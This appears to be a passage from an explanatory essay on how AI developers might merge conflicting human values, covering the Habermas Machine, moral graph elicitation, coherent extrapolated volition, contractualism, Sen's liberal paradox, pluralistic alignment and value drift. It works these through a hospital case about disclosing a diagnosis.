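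The veto depends on how often the model writes each kind of statement. If half of its statements favoured Tell and a quarter favoured each of the others, only Tell would survive. Chooi and colleagues accept this dependence and think it can be useful. Suppose a model writes 99 neutral statements that voters find interchangeable and one that insults a minority. If a slight majority prefers the insult, the Schulze rule selects it, while the veto core lets the minority block it. But someone has to choose a model that all sides accept as a neutral starting point.

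It is also unclear how much the machine's internal vote contributes. In a follow-up, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) credit this vote with most of the machine's success in winning endorsement. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) ran the same method with a different language model and found no clear gain from more candidate statements. The method scored 15.54 on an automated measure (lower is better) with one candidate, which leaves nothing to vote on, and 15.55 with 50. No people judged those statements, so the original experiments are better evidence about what people endorse.

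Other critics doubt that consensus is the right aim. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that Habermas never made consensus the goal of deliberation, and that optimising for it may conflict with people's autonomy in reaching their own views. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, examines the idea of democracy built into the machine's design. Developers can partly answer these critics by changing the system's goal. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) notes that the same system could write a statement of where a group disagrees. This would be more useful to a hospital that needs to know which cases remain open.

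Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg raised a different concern in a 2025 letter to *Science*, which MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)* summarises. People may trust the machine because they think it is objective, without realising that its designers chose the ranking method and how to tune the model. This matters because people's endorsement may depend partly on believing the process was fair.

### The moral graph

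The Habermas Machine looks for wording that people with different positions can accept. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman proposed asking people which values are wiser, in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024). Their method, Moral Graph Elicitation, has three stages:

1. A language model interviews people about how an AI should respond in a particular context, such as a request for advice about abortion. It records each person's value on a card that describes what they would pay attention to when choosing.
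2. People read stories about someone moving from one value to another and judge whether the change is a gain in wisdom.
3. Each link in the *moral graph* records a context, a value and another value that people consider wiser in that context.

To read the graph, a developer selects a context and follows the links to the values that people consider wisest. In the hospital, one card might be "make sure she has every fact" and another "notice what she is ready to hear, and answer that truthfully". Someone in A could consider the second wiser because it keeps the concern for truth and adds something the first lacks. A patient who can't speak would be a different context with its own links, so the graph deals directly with conflicts of scope.

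The team tried this with 500 people representative of the US population and three divisive prompts. According to *New paper on aligning AI with human values*, a post announcing the results, 89.1% felt well represented and 89% thought the final graph was fair, even if their value wasn't voted the wisest. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked highest without anyone defining who counted as an expert.

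Those figures are impressive for such topics, but they measure satisfaction with the process. The prompts were also easier than the hospital case in one respect, because people who disagree about whether abortion should be legal may still agree on how to talk to someone considering one, and the chatbot's reply doesn't bind anyone else. Judgments about wisdom can also form a cycle, as they would if A, B and C each ranked the values behind the three options as they ranked the options.

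In the comments on the post, one reader asked how sensible changes to the process would affect the results. Readers also credited much of the success to the language model's own common sense in applying the values, and hoped future versions would address moral conflict.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Real discussions are short, and the people in them are tired, partly informed and sometimes stubborn. In 2004 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a powerful AI should work out what people would want under far better conditions. He called this humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition*. *New paper on aligning AI with human values* quotes a definition of it as what we would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together.

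The definition covers only wishes that converge, so where the extrapolated wishes diverge, the AI has no shared wish to act on. By Yudkowsky's criteria, coherence grows with the number of people who would agree, how strongly they would feel and how confidently the AI can predict this, and active opposition reduces it. He did not mean a majority vote among the extrapolated people. He also wanted preventing something to require less agreement than bringing it about.

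Suppose the extrapolated members of A, B and C all objected to lying to patients but still disagreed about whether to tell them everything. An assistant that followed their coherent volition would refuse to lie but have no further instructions. That is a reasonable limit for an AI that might otherwise reshape the world, but in a hospital, doing nothing means the patient doesn't hear her diagnosis, which is close to what some relatives want.

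Klingefjord and his co-authors object that it is unclear how an AI would carry out the extrapolation, and that the extrapolation treats people as black boxes whose wishes the AI has to simulate. People can inspect a moral graph and trace bad behaviour to a particular context. But a graph records what people consider wise today, so it can contain the errors that Yudkowsky wanted to remove. The team hopes that a future AI could propose new links for people to check.

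### Reflective equilibrium

John Rawls's method of *reflective equilibrium* is a more modest procedure that people can carry out themselves. *The Human-AI Reflective Equilibrium*, an essay on applying the method to AI, describes how it works. People start with their judgments about particular cases, formulate a principle that accounts for them, and apply it to similar cases. If the results seem wrong, they revise the principle or the judgments until the two fit again.

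Someone in A might start from the judgment that a patient with cancer should hear everything and adopt the principle "give patients as much information as possible". She then considers a patient who has asked not to know how long he will live, and she sympathizes with him. She can make an exception to the principle or decide that her sympathy is misplaced. Neither the principle nor her judgment about a case automatically has priority.

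Norman Daniels later distinguished *narrow* equilibrium, which people reach by fitting principles to their own judgments, from *wide* equilibrium, which also requires them to consider rival moral views and background theories, such as theories of what a person is. Seeking wide equilibrium is more likely to expose a mistake, because judgments and principles that fit each other may reflect the same prejudice.

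The method makes each subgroup's verdicts more coherent, which would give the developer better material to merge, but different subgroups may still disagree. The essay warns against expecting universal agreement and suggests that people train AI systems on more coherent versions of their own moralities.

### Resource-rational contractualism

*Contractualism* bases moral rules on what people would agree to under fair conditions. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an AI approximate that agreement as well as its time and computing power allow. It could bring the parties together to bargain, simulate the bargain using models of them, or apply a rule saved from an earlier agreement. Each method can address a single case, how much weight each party's welfare gets, or a rule for many cases.

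In one version of the proposal, the benefit of an arrangement $x$ is the Nash product of the parties' gains. The AI then chooses the mechanism $m$ with the highest expected benefit after costs:

$$\max_{m}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\prod_{i} \Delta u_i(x_m) - C(m, x_m)\Big]$$

Here $x_m$ is the arrangement that the mechanism produces, $\Delta u_i$ is party $i$'s gain and $C$ is the cost of using the mechanism. In the diagnosis example with the doctors' old practice as the alternative, the product of the gains was 42 for Tell and 10 for Ask. Suppose a saved rule gives Ask at no cost, and a simulated bargain gives Tell. The bargain is worthwhile only if its cost is less than 32.

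But subtracting a cost makes the result depend on how the scores are scaled, a problem the Nash product alone avoids. With a bargaining cost of 40, the saved rule is better by 10 to 2 on the original scores. Doubling B's scores raises the products to 84 for the bargain and 20 for the saved rule, so after subtracting the cost, the bargain is better by 44 to 20. The AI would switch from the saved rule to bargaining, and its decision would change, although nobody's preferences had changed.

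The approach also depends on the groups being able to agree. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) acknowledges that stakeholders might not, but argues that in many cases an AI system hardly affects anyone other than its users, so all that is lost is the gains from cooperation. That is true of a personal chatbot, but the patient and her family can't act separately so easily if they disagree.

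### Would idealised groups converge?

The argument for convergence is that ideal reflection removes ignorance and confusion, which cause much of our disagreement. In the citizens' assembly, groups that discussed the same question separately often moved in the same direction, which gives this argument some support. Tessler and colleagues found no sign that groups moved further towards a position when the machine's statements favoured it, though a test on one small assembly could easily miss a modest effect.

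However, a conflict of weight may involve no ignorance or confusion. *The Human-AI Reflective Equilibrium* points out that philosophers have argued about ethics for centuries without agreeing. Defenders can reply that philosophers aren't ideal reasoners either, since they have limited knowledge and short lives. But that reply could be made about any failure to agree, so it gives a developer no reason to expect convergence in a particular case. The assembly suggests that groups will move closer on some questions and stay where they are on others.

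Simulating the discussion with language models wouldn't settle the matter. Flechtner reviews 1,980 discussions among groups of five AI agents on 12 topics from citizens' assemblies. The conversations were about as respectful and well argued as human ones. However, the agents started with about a third of the diversity of human groups, and discussion moved them further apart, whereas it usually brings people closer together. Their reasoning became only slightly more consistent, with smaller gains on ethically contested questions than on practical ones. Giving the agents different personas didn't reproduce the human pattern. If simulated versions of A, B and C agreed, it might be because one language model had played all three.

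### Does the order of reflection matter?

People who start with the same judgments can reach different conclusions depending on what they consider first. Recall the statements that the patient can decide for herself (p), that the assistant must tell everything to whoever can decide (q), and that it must tell the patient everything (r), where r holds exactly when p and q do. Suppose someone is inclined to accept p and q but reject r. She has to give up one of these judgments:

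| Judgments she settles first | What she must then conclude | Whose position this is |
|---|---|---|
| Accept p and q | Accept r | A's |
| Accept p, reject r | Reject q | B's |
| Accept q, reject r | Reject p | C's |

All three results are coherent, and each matches one of the subgroups in the earlier example, so reflection can create the disagreement it was meant to remove.

The outcome of a real discussion also depends on its format. In the Habermas Machine experiments, people's views converged when they worked with a mediator's statements but not when they only rated one another's opinions. *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) compared two kinds of chatbot, those that tried to win an argument and those that looked for common ground, and concluded that the design of the dialogue affected how people's attitudes to the opposing group changed. A developer who chooses the format therefore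 has some control over the revised values.

One answer is to repeat the reflection in many orders and formats and keep only what survives in all of them. This protects people from an arbitrary sequence and resembles Yudkowsky's demand for confident predictions. But the three conclusions in the table have no verdict in common, so this test would leave all three statements undecided. Another answer is that some orders are better than others. For example, a doctor's assessment of whether the patient can decide should come before anyone's opinion about it. That works for facts, but the subgroups disagree partly about whether to trust a general duty or a firm judgment about a case.

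### Can a prediction bind a group?

Suppose a model predicts that, after enough reflection, group C would accept the patient's right to decide, but C's members have never reflected in this way and still side with the family. The best argument for acting on the prediction is that we already do something similar for people who can't be consulted, as when doctors treat an unconscious patient according to what she would have wanted. Another argument is that people have limited attention for deliberation. *Habermolt* (2026), which proposes that AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, points out that an AI mediator can process thousands of opinions, but participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops.

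The objection is that C's members are conscious and have said no. If the developer overrules them based on a prediction of what they would want after reflection, they can't show that the prediction is wrong, because any protest can count as a sign that they haven't reflected enough. Such predictions aren't reliable enough to justify overruling people. Veri (2026), in *Künstliche Intelligenz wirkt vernünftig. Aber denkt sie wie wir?* ("Artificial intelligence seems reasonable. But does it think like us?"), describes a study of 60 language models and 190 citizens who had taken part in public deliberations, and advises caution because an answer can sound plausible without good arguments behind it.

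C's unreflective view may not be neutral either, since it could rest on a factual error that its members would be embarrassed to discover. That is a good reason to tell them about the error and ask again. The Habermas Machine already limits the role of prediction by using its reward models only to produce a shortlist and having people vote on the final statements. Levine and colleagues also treat when and how to bring people back into the process as a central question for their approach. When there is no time to ask, a prediction may be the best guide available, but the developer should record it as a guess and put it to the group later.

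Developers could also test the predictions by having a model forecast each subgroup's revised verdicts on a set of cases, then holding the discussions with real members and comparing the results. If the model predicted that C would accept the patient's own choice, but C's members still sided with the family, the forecast would not entitle the assistant to speak for them, even if the forecasts for A and B were accurate.

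## Deciding the conflicts that remain

A capable patient asks to hear everything, and her family asks the assistant to say nothing. The subgroups may still disagree about this case after discussing it, but the assistant has to either answer her or not. Courts and federal states regularly deal with lasting disagreements, and many proposals for AI systems borrow their methods.

### Precedent and interpretation

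In Caputo's account, a judge looks for the rules that apply, then for earlier cases, and extends the pattern she finds in them to the new case. If the pattern doesn't settle the case, she weighs the competing interests. She then gives her reasons, and her decision becomes a precedent that can bind later judges even if they disagree with it.

Caputo argues that a language model works in much the same way. Its training data serve as precedent, the prompt is the new case, and alignment supplies principles for when the most likely answer isn't a good one. He draws on two theories of judging. Ronald Dworkin thought judges should look for the principles that best justify past decisions as a whole, which resembles Constitutional AI. Cass Sunstein thought they mostly reason by analogy from one case to the next, and that people can agree on a verdict without agreeing on the reason. Sunstein's account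 is a better fit for subgroups with different values. For example, A and C might both want a doctor to deliver the news in person, A because a doctor can answer questions and C because the family can be there.

The reasons for past verdicts matter as much as the verdicts themselves. Suppose the hospital has already decided two cases in which the family asked it not to tell the patient. It told an alert woman of 40 everything, and it let the family decide for a confused woman of 85. The new patient is 85 and alert. If age explains the two verdicts, her family decides, and if alertness explains them, she does. If the hospital had recorded that it let the family decide because the second patient was too confused to, it would be easy to see that the new patient should decide for herself.

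Following precedent makes verdicts more coherent over time, but it gives the earliest cases a lot of influence, including any the hospital got wrong. Courts can correct a bad precedent slowly, through later cases and appeals, but a deployed model can repeat a mistake in millions of conversations before anyone reviews it.

### How much discretion annotators and models use

Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, measured how often principles leave the decision to whoever applies them. They used the 21 statements that had started the discussion in the Collective Constitutional AI experiment. For each pair of responses in two safety datasets, GPT-4o judged which response each principle favoured, if either. There were three possible results:

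- **Consensus.** At least one principle favours a response, and none favours the other.
- **Conflict.** Some principles favour one response and some the other.
- **Indifference.** No principle favours either response.

Only 15% to 20% of the pairs produced a conflict. In the rest, the principles either agreed or gave no guidance. Developers can't easily eliminate both conflicts and gaps in guidance, because adding principles leaves fewer gaps but usually creates more conflicts, while dropping controversial principles does the reverse.

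The team then compared people's choices with those of several models. The table's first measure is how often an annotator went against a consensus. The second is the share of pairs of principles that a model ranks in the opposite order from people, so unrelated rankings would score about 50%. Each ranking is based on which principles the annotator sides with in conflicts. HH is the harmlessness part of Anthropic's dataset, and PKU is a similar dataset from Peking University.

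| Annotator | Against consensus, HH | Against consensus, PKU | Opposite order, HH | Opposite order, PKU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 28.9% | 14.4% | – | – |
| Llama reward model fitted to people's choices | 21.8% | 13.6% | 14.3% | 15.9% |
| Llama-3 8B before RLHF | 66.1% | 48.2% | 69.0% | 51.3% |
| Llama-3 8B after RLHF | 67.3% | 50.3% | 71.2% | 51.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 6.9% | 36.6% | 22.2% |
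| GPT-4o | 0.7% | 0.9% | 35.1% | 25.1% |

The reward model learned people's priorities fairly well, but the language model trained on such rewards did not. Merging reward models carefully therefore doesn't guarantee that the finished system will settle conflicts the same way. However, the team tested the language models by asking them to choose between two responses, which may not match how they behave when they write their own.

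The 28.9% figure for people is less certain, because it depends on GPT-4o's reading of the principles. GPT-4o's own score is near zero for the same reason. Buyl and colleagues acknowledge that even deciding whether a response is cruel can take discretion. Some people who went against the consensus may also have had a good reason outside the 21 principles.

### Protected claims

Some claims seem too important to balance against others case by case. The European Union's ban on torture, for instance, is absolute, while freedom of expression can give way to public safety. People's choices between responses alone are unlikely to produce an absolute priority. In the HH data, people sided with "reject cruelty" and "avoid racism and sexism" more often than with most other principles, but they followed no principle in every conflict.

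A developer can add the priority separately, by first removing every option that violates a protected claim and then applying the merge rule to the rest. This check has to stay outside the merged reward because a single reward can almost never express strict priority. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* gives the example of letting copyright holders veto the copying of their work, even if most users would enjoy an AI system that could reproduce it.

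*AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (Bao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) recommends a similar order. Hard limits on safety, legality and privacy come first. If the system lacks information, it asks a question, declines to answer or passes the case to someone else. If the people affected persistently disagree, it can present several positions, adapt to a legitimate local context, or start a process that includes them.

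Current models rarely do this unprompted. Bao and colleagues wrote 91 test prompts involving conflicting objectives, disagreement or missing information, and collected 364 responses from four models. Only 13.7% of the responses handled the difficulty properly, or 27.2% counting partial successes. The team presents the test as a demonstration, and because they wrote the prompts to be difficult, the figures don't measure how often models fail in ordinary use.

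Protecting rights is simplest when there is only one. If the patient has a right to her diagnosis and her relatives have a right to keep a hereditary disease private, the hospital needs another rule to rank them. It also has to decide who draws up the list of protected rights, and a subgroup that loses under the merge rule has an incentive to describe its preference as a right.

### Sen's liberal paradox

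Protected claims can also conflict with the Pareto condition. Suppose a mother and daughter have both taken a test for an inherited disease, and each has a protected claim to decide whether she hears her own result. The clinic has one counselling appointment left, so the assistant can tell only the mother, only the daughter, or neither.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
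| Mother | Neither | Mother only | Daughter only |
| Daughter | Mother only | Daughter only | Neither |

The mother would prefer that nobody knew, but she would rather hear bad news herself than have her daughter hear it. The daughter thinks people should know, and that her mother needs to know most.

"Mother only" and "Neither" differ only in whether the mother hears her own result. That is her decision, so her preference puts "Neither" above "Mother only". By the same reasoning, the daughter's claim puts "Daughter only" above "Neither". But both women prefer "Mother only" to "Daughter only", so the Pareto condition ranks "Mother only" above "Daughter only", which makes the ranking circular. Whatever the assistant does, it overrides a protected claim or ignores a unanimous preference.

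Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that this problem is general, using the example of two people and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. No rule can accept any rankings, satisfy the Pareto condition, avoid cycles and give at least two people the final say over one pair of options each. For the proof, let one person decide between $x$ and $y$ and another between $z$ and $w$. Suppose they hold these rankings, from best to worst:

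- the first person: $w, x, y, z$
- the second person: $y, z, w, x$

The first person's claim puts $x$ above $y$, and both people prefer $y$ to $z$. The second person's claim puts $z$ above $w$, and both prefer $w$ to $x$. The merged ranking therefore forms a cycle. If the two pairs share an option, the same argument works with three options, as in the clinic. If both people have the final say over the same pair, any disagreement about it produces a contradiction.

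One response is to let people trade their claims. The mother could agree to hear her result if her daughter gives up the appointment, and both would prefer this to the outcome when each uses her own claim. But a hospital might reasonably refuse to arrange the trade, because the mother would be hearing news she doesn't want in order to keep her daughter from news the daughter does want.

The other response is to ignore people's preferences about someone else's protected decision. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* uses the term *welfare preferences* for preferences about one's own welfare only. The mother wants not to hear and the daughter wants to hear, so if the assistant counts only these preferences, telling only the daughter satisfies both. The Pareto condition is therefore harder to accept than it seemed when the options were only Tell, Ask and Family. If subgroups A, B and C all preferred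 that some patient hear nothing, their agreement wouldn't settle the matter, because the patient might have a claim to decide for herself.

### Separate jurisdictions

If the groups can live apart on some question, each can follow its own values. Whether an AI system can support this depends on what kind of pluralism it has. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, define three kinds:

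| Kind | What the system does | In the diagnosis example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overton | Presents all the reasonable answers | Explains the cases for Tell, Ask and Family | Someone must decide what counts as reasonable |
| Steerable | Answers faithfully from a chosen perspective | Follows C's values where C's rule applies | Someone must decide which perspectives to allow, and a broad label can stereotype people |
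| Distributional | Gives each answer as often as a population would | Chooses Tell 40% of the time, Ask 35% and Family 25% | Repeats harmful views in proportion to their support |

(The name "Overton" comes from the Overton window, the range of political ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time.)

An Overton answer gives an overview of the debate, which would suit a medical student writing an essay about disclosure but is no use to a patient who has asked whether she has cancer. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to give Overton answers, without the separate community models and summariser that *Modular Pluralism* needed. A distributional system gives one answer but effectively picks it at random, and Sorensen and colleagues warn against such randomness where behaviour has to be tightly controlled. Steerable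 systems make separate jurisdictions possible, since each group can have a version that follows its values.

*Decentralising LLM Alignment* (2025) sketches such an arrangement for characters in video games. Each community aligns the model that represents it without asking other groups for permission, and a faction that disagrees can split off, such as bankers who leave the main group to form "bankers for Bitcoin". Communities share a small licensed add-on to the model instead of their raw data, which gives them some control over how studios use it. The game studio may still have to moderate what the characters say, so one central authority remains.

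*Hierarchical federated alignment* adds a common layer on purpose. Each community's model learns mainly from its own members' feedback, but weak feedback from everyone also adjusts every model, to keep each one within limits that the rest of humanity can tolerate. The scheme is only an idea so far. Suppose a community's own ratings count for 80% and everyone else's for 20%:

| Practice | Members' rating | Everyone else's rating | Result |
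|---|---|---|---|
| An unusual form of greeting | 2 | −1 | 1.4 |
| Encouraging attacks on outsiders | 2 | −10 | −0.4 |
| A harmless rite that outsiders despise | 2 | −10 | −0.4 |

The common layer rightly discourages the attacks, but it also discourages the rite because the ratings don't distinguish harm from dislike. This is Sen's difficulty again, with communities in place of the mother and daughter. The common layer would work better if it counted only effects on outsiders, but someone would have to judge what those effects are. The layer also needs a rule for merging everyone's feedback, although a mistake in that rule would do less damage because the layer has less influence.

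### When one group's rule affects another

*Aligned with Whom?* (2022) distinguishes *direct alignment*, in which a system pursues its operator's goals, from *social alignment*, in which it pursues goals consistent with society's. The two differ mainly in whether they account for the system's effects on people other than the operator. The paper traces social misalignment to operators who break existing norms and to new capabilities whose effects no existing norm covers. Making a system follow its operator more faithfully would solve neither problem and could make the first worse.

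Suppose C's hospital follows its own rule of letting families decide what patients hear. A patient who isn't told about an infectious disease can infect visitors and neighbours who never accepted the rule. A limit on harm to others would deal with this case, since every subgroup can see that infection spreads.

It is harder to decide whose rule should apply to the patient whose family asks for silence. A and B would say that her diagnosis is hers alone, so her own group's rule should govern it. C could reply that a grave illness affects the whole family, who will care for her and grieve for her. Both sides accept that each group should govern its own affairs, but they disagree about whose affair this is, and settling that requires deciding the original dispute.

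When members of a family fall under different countries' laws, courts use rules to determine which law applies, for example based on where a person lives. A hospital could similarly let each patient choose, on admission, whether her family may decide for her. This would give C's members what they want for themselves without imposing it on anyone else, but it wouldn't satisfy relatives in C whose mother chose to hear everything.

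### The case against a single value system

Some critics think developers shouldn't try to build one merged value system. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* makes three objections. People may not have preferences that fit on one scale, let alone a scale that others share. Working out and maximising everyone's combined preferences would take an impossible amount of computation. And developers answer to investors and governments, so a system meant to serve everyone impartially would more likely serve whoever built it.

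The paper proposes aligning each kind of AI system with norms that people negotiate for its role. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, for instance, and a personal assistant should help its user without harming others. Preferences would still be useful as evidence, but they would no longer be the target of alignment. The people affected would need to agree only on a limited set of standards, which is much easier than agreeing on a ranking of every possible outcome.

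The role of a hospital assistant could include norms that all three subgroups accept. They might agree that the assistant must never lie to a patient, and that a doctor should be the first to deliver a grave diagnosis. In many cases the assistant would then only have to say that the doctor will come and discuss the results. This is a good rule for software, but it leaves the doctor to resolve the conflict.

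In a related proposal, Gabriel (2025) argues for aligning AI systems with principles that come out of a fair process, which can differ from one context to another. He makes the case in *A Matter of Principle?*, a talk that shares its title with his paper with Geoff Keeling. He argues that it isn't enough to follow people's intentions or to be helpful, honest and harmless, because both aims leave too much undecided when several parties are involved, and neither adequately addresses the need to justify an AI system's actions to the people they affect. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) similarly suggests that a fair process of public deliberation should determine how far each party's claims extend.

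*The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims* applies the philosopher John Broome's view that fairness requires us to respect claims in proportion to their strength, and argues for some randomness in automated decisions. A lottery weighted by the strength of each claim would suit the earlier case of two slightly unequal claims to one dose of a drug. It is much less convincing for the diagnosis, because a diagnosis isn't a scarce good.

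MINT's *Paper in AI & Society (2025)* summarises an argument by Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov that is more pessimistic about current methods. They examine crowdsourcing, RLHF and Constitutional AI and conclude that none makes an AI system's verdicts justified or politically legitimate where reasonable people disagree about morality.

The obvious reply to these critics is that a system whose actions bind everyone still has to act in one way. If A, B and C still disagree after a perfectly fair process, they need a rule for deciding, such as a vote. That rule is a merge rule, with the weaknesses that Arrow and others identified. Negotiated norms can also clash. The hospital's assistant may have to answer the patient truthfully, while the family's assistant has instructions to keep the news from her, and she could ask them both.

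The reply is correct, but the hospital needs only a single verdict for this patient and similar treatment for similar patients, not a complete ranking of honesty, comfort and family loyalty for every situation. Trying to build such a ranking creates conflicts that might never come up in practice. A fair process also gives the losing side a better reason to accept the result than a formula it had no part in choosing does. Developers could therefore merge values only for the decisions that a system has to make for everyone, and leave the rest to individuals and groups.

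### When values change

A verdict that suits the subgroups today may not suit them in twenty years. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* proposes a way to update a system without retraining it:

1. Learn a few shared reward functions and each person's weights on them.
2. When the system has to respond, have a language model write several candidates. A jury of personal reward models ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner.
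3. Later, ask new people a small number of the original questions. Keep the shared functions fixed, learn only the new people's weights, and add them to the pool of jurors.

The last step requires only a handful of numbers for each new juror. The paper tests the method on simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, with hand-chosen weights on six moral concerns, such as care, equality and authority. The personal reward models ordered pairs of responses correctly 86% to 91% of the time.

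Thirty jurors then voted on responses about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft under four voting rules. With jurors from a single century, all four rules usually picked the same response in seven of nine cases. With jurors from all three centuries, they did so for only one of the three questions. On gender equality and marriage, the mixed jury usually chose the 16th-century favourite under two rules (plurality and instant-runoff voting) and the 20th-century favourite under the other two (Borda and Copeland). It didn't usually choose the 21st-century favourite under any rule. The jurors were invented and voted on only three questions, but the result suggests that adding new jurors to old ones may not update a system much.

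The paper therefore suggests a *sliding window*, in which jurors leave the pool after $\omega$ periods. If the population's values move by at most $\delta$ in each period, the gap between the jury and the current population is at most

$$\text{estimation error} + \text{sampling error} + \frac{(\omega - 1)\,\delta}{2}$$

The last term measures how out of date the jury is. Jurors from the current period are up to date, those from one period ago are out of date by at most $\delta$, and so on, so the average over a window of $\omega$ periods is at most $(\omega-1)\delta/2$. If $\delta$ is 0.02, a window of 5 periods adds at most 0.04, and one of 21 adds at most 0.20. A shorter window is more current but has fewer jurors, so its sampling error is larger.

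The bound doesn't account for a sudden shift in values larger than $\delta$, and it covers only values that the original reward functions can express. If people came to care about something new, such as whether a machine or a person delivers a diagnosis, new weights on the old functions couldn't represent it.

A further problem is that the system may influence the values it is supposed to track. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model people whose AI assistants pull them towards the values they used to hold. At each step, a person's values move towards what suits current conditions, at rate $w$, and towards the assistant's model of her, at rate $\alpha$. The assistant updates that model at rate $\lambda$. If conditions change at a steady speed $v$, and we leave out random changes and the influence of other people, the equations imply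 that her values trail behind by

$$\frac{v}{w}\Big(1 + \frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\Big)$$

With $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, she is three times as far behind as she would be without the assistant. If the assistant learns faster, at $\lambda = 0.4$, she is only 1.5 times as far behind. The model is very simple and assumes that fitting current conditions is good, which Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge isn't always true. But if the effect is real, a survey of new jurors would partly measure the old system's influence, and the developer could mistake that for continued support.

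Revision also conflicts with precedent, since a hospital that always follows its past decisions can't revise them. Courts allow exceptions to precedent, and Caputo cites the US Supreme Court's 2022 abortion ruling, in which the majority described following precedent as a norm but not an absolute command. An AI system would need a stated test for when to abandon a precedent, such as a lasting shift in every subgroup's values, so that one unusual survey couldn't overturn it.

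### A worked case

These methods can be used in sequence. The order below is only an example, and others would be defensible. The patient has asked to hear everything, but her family has asked that she be told nothing.

1. **Check the facts.** A doctor finds that the patient can decide for herself. Since she has asked for everything, Tell and Ask now require the same action, so only two options remain: disclose or let the family decide. With two options, majorities can no longer form a cycle.
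2. **Check the meanings.** A and B take respect to mean answering her, and C takes it to mean going through her family. The hospital records these as separate values. The subgroups now understand one another better, but they still disagree.
3. **Look for a shared principle.** All three subgroups reject lying to her, so the assistant may not tell her that the results are fine. A and B also accept that a capable patient decides what she hears, but C doesn't, so this principle can't settle the case.
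4. **Apply protected claims and precedent.** Suppose the law gives capable patients a right to their own diagnosis. The assistant, or the doctor it calls, tells her.
5. **Separate the jurisdictions.** The hospital reaches this step only if the patient has a claim to decide but has handed the decision to her family, as C's members might. Her choice then determines whose rule applies.
6. **Use the stated merge rule.** If nothing else has settled the case, the hospital uses a rule that it announced in advance, such as the sum weighted by population share.

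The fourth step carries the decision here, and the subgroups' value models contribute nothing to it. Small changes in the case move the decision to a different step:

| Change to the case | Step that decides | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| None | Protected claim | Disclose |
| She can't decide, and all subgroups let families decide for such patients | Shared principle | Family |
| She has asked staff to leave everything to her family | Separate jurisdictions | Family |
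| No law or precedent applies | Merge rule | Disclose |
| No law or precedent applies, and she says "whatever you think best" | Merge rule | Tell under the sum, Ask under maximin |

For the fourth row, the hospital needs new scores, because the original ones didn't describe a patient who had asked to be told everything. Suppose A, B and C now give disclosure scores of 10, 10 and 3, and give leaving it to the family scores of 0, 4 and 10. Disclosure wins by 8.25 to 3.90 under the weighted sum, and by 3 to 0 under maximin. The earlier steps have narrowed the question enough that both rules give the same answer. The choice of rule matters again in the last row, where all three options are still open and the original scores apply.

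The protected claim matters most when the patient's view is unpopular. If C made up 60% of the population and A and B 20% each, the weighted sum would favour the family by 6.8 to 5.8, and the patient would get her answer only because the law protects her claim. But in a country where the family has the legal right to decide, a hospital could follow the same six steps for the same patient and subgroups and withhold the answer from her.
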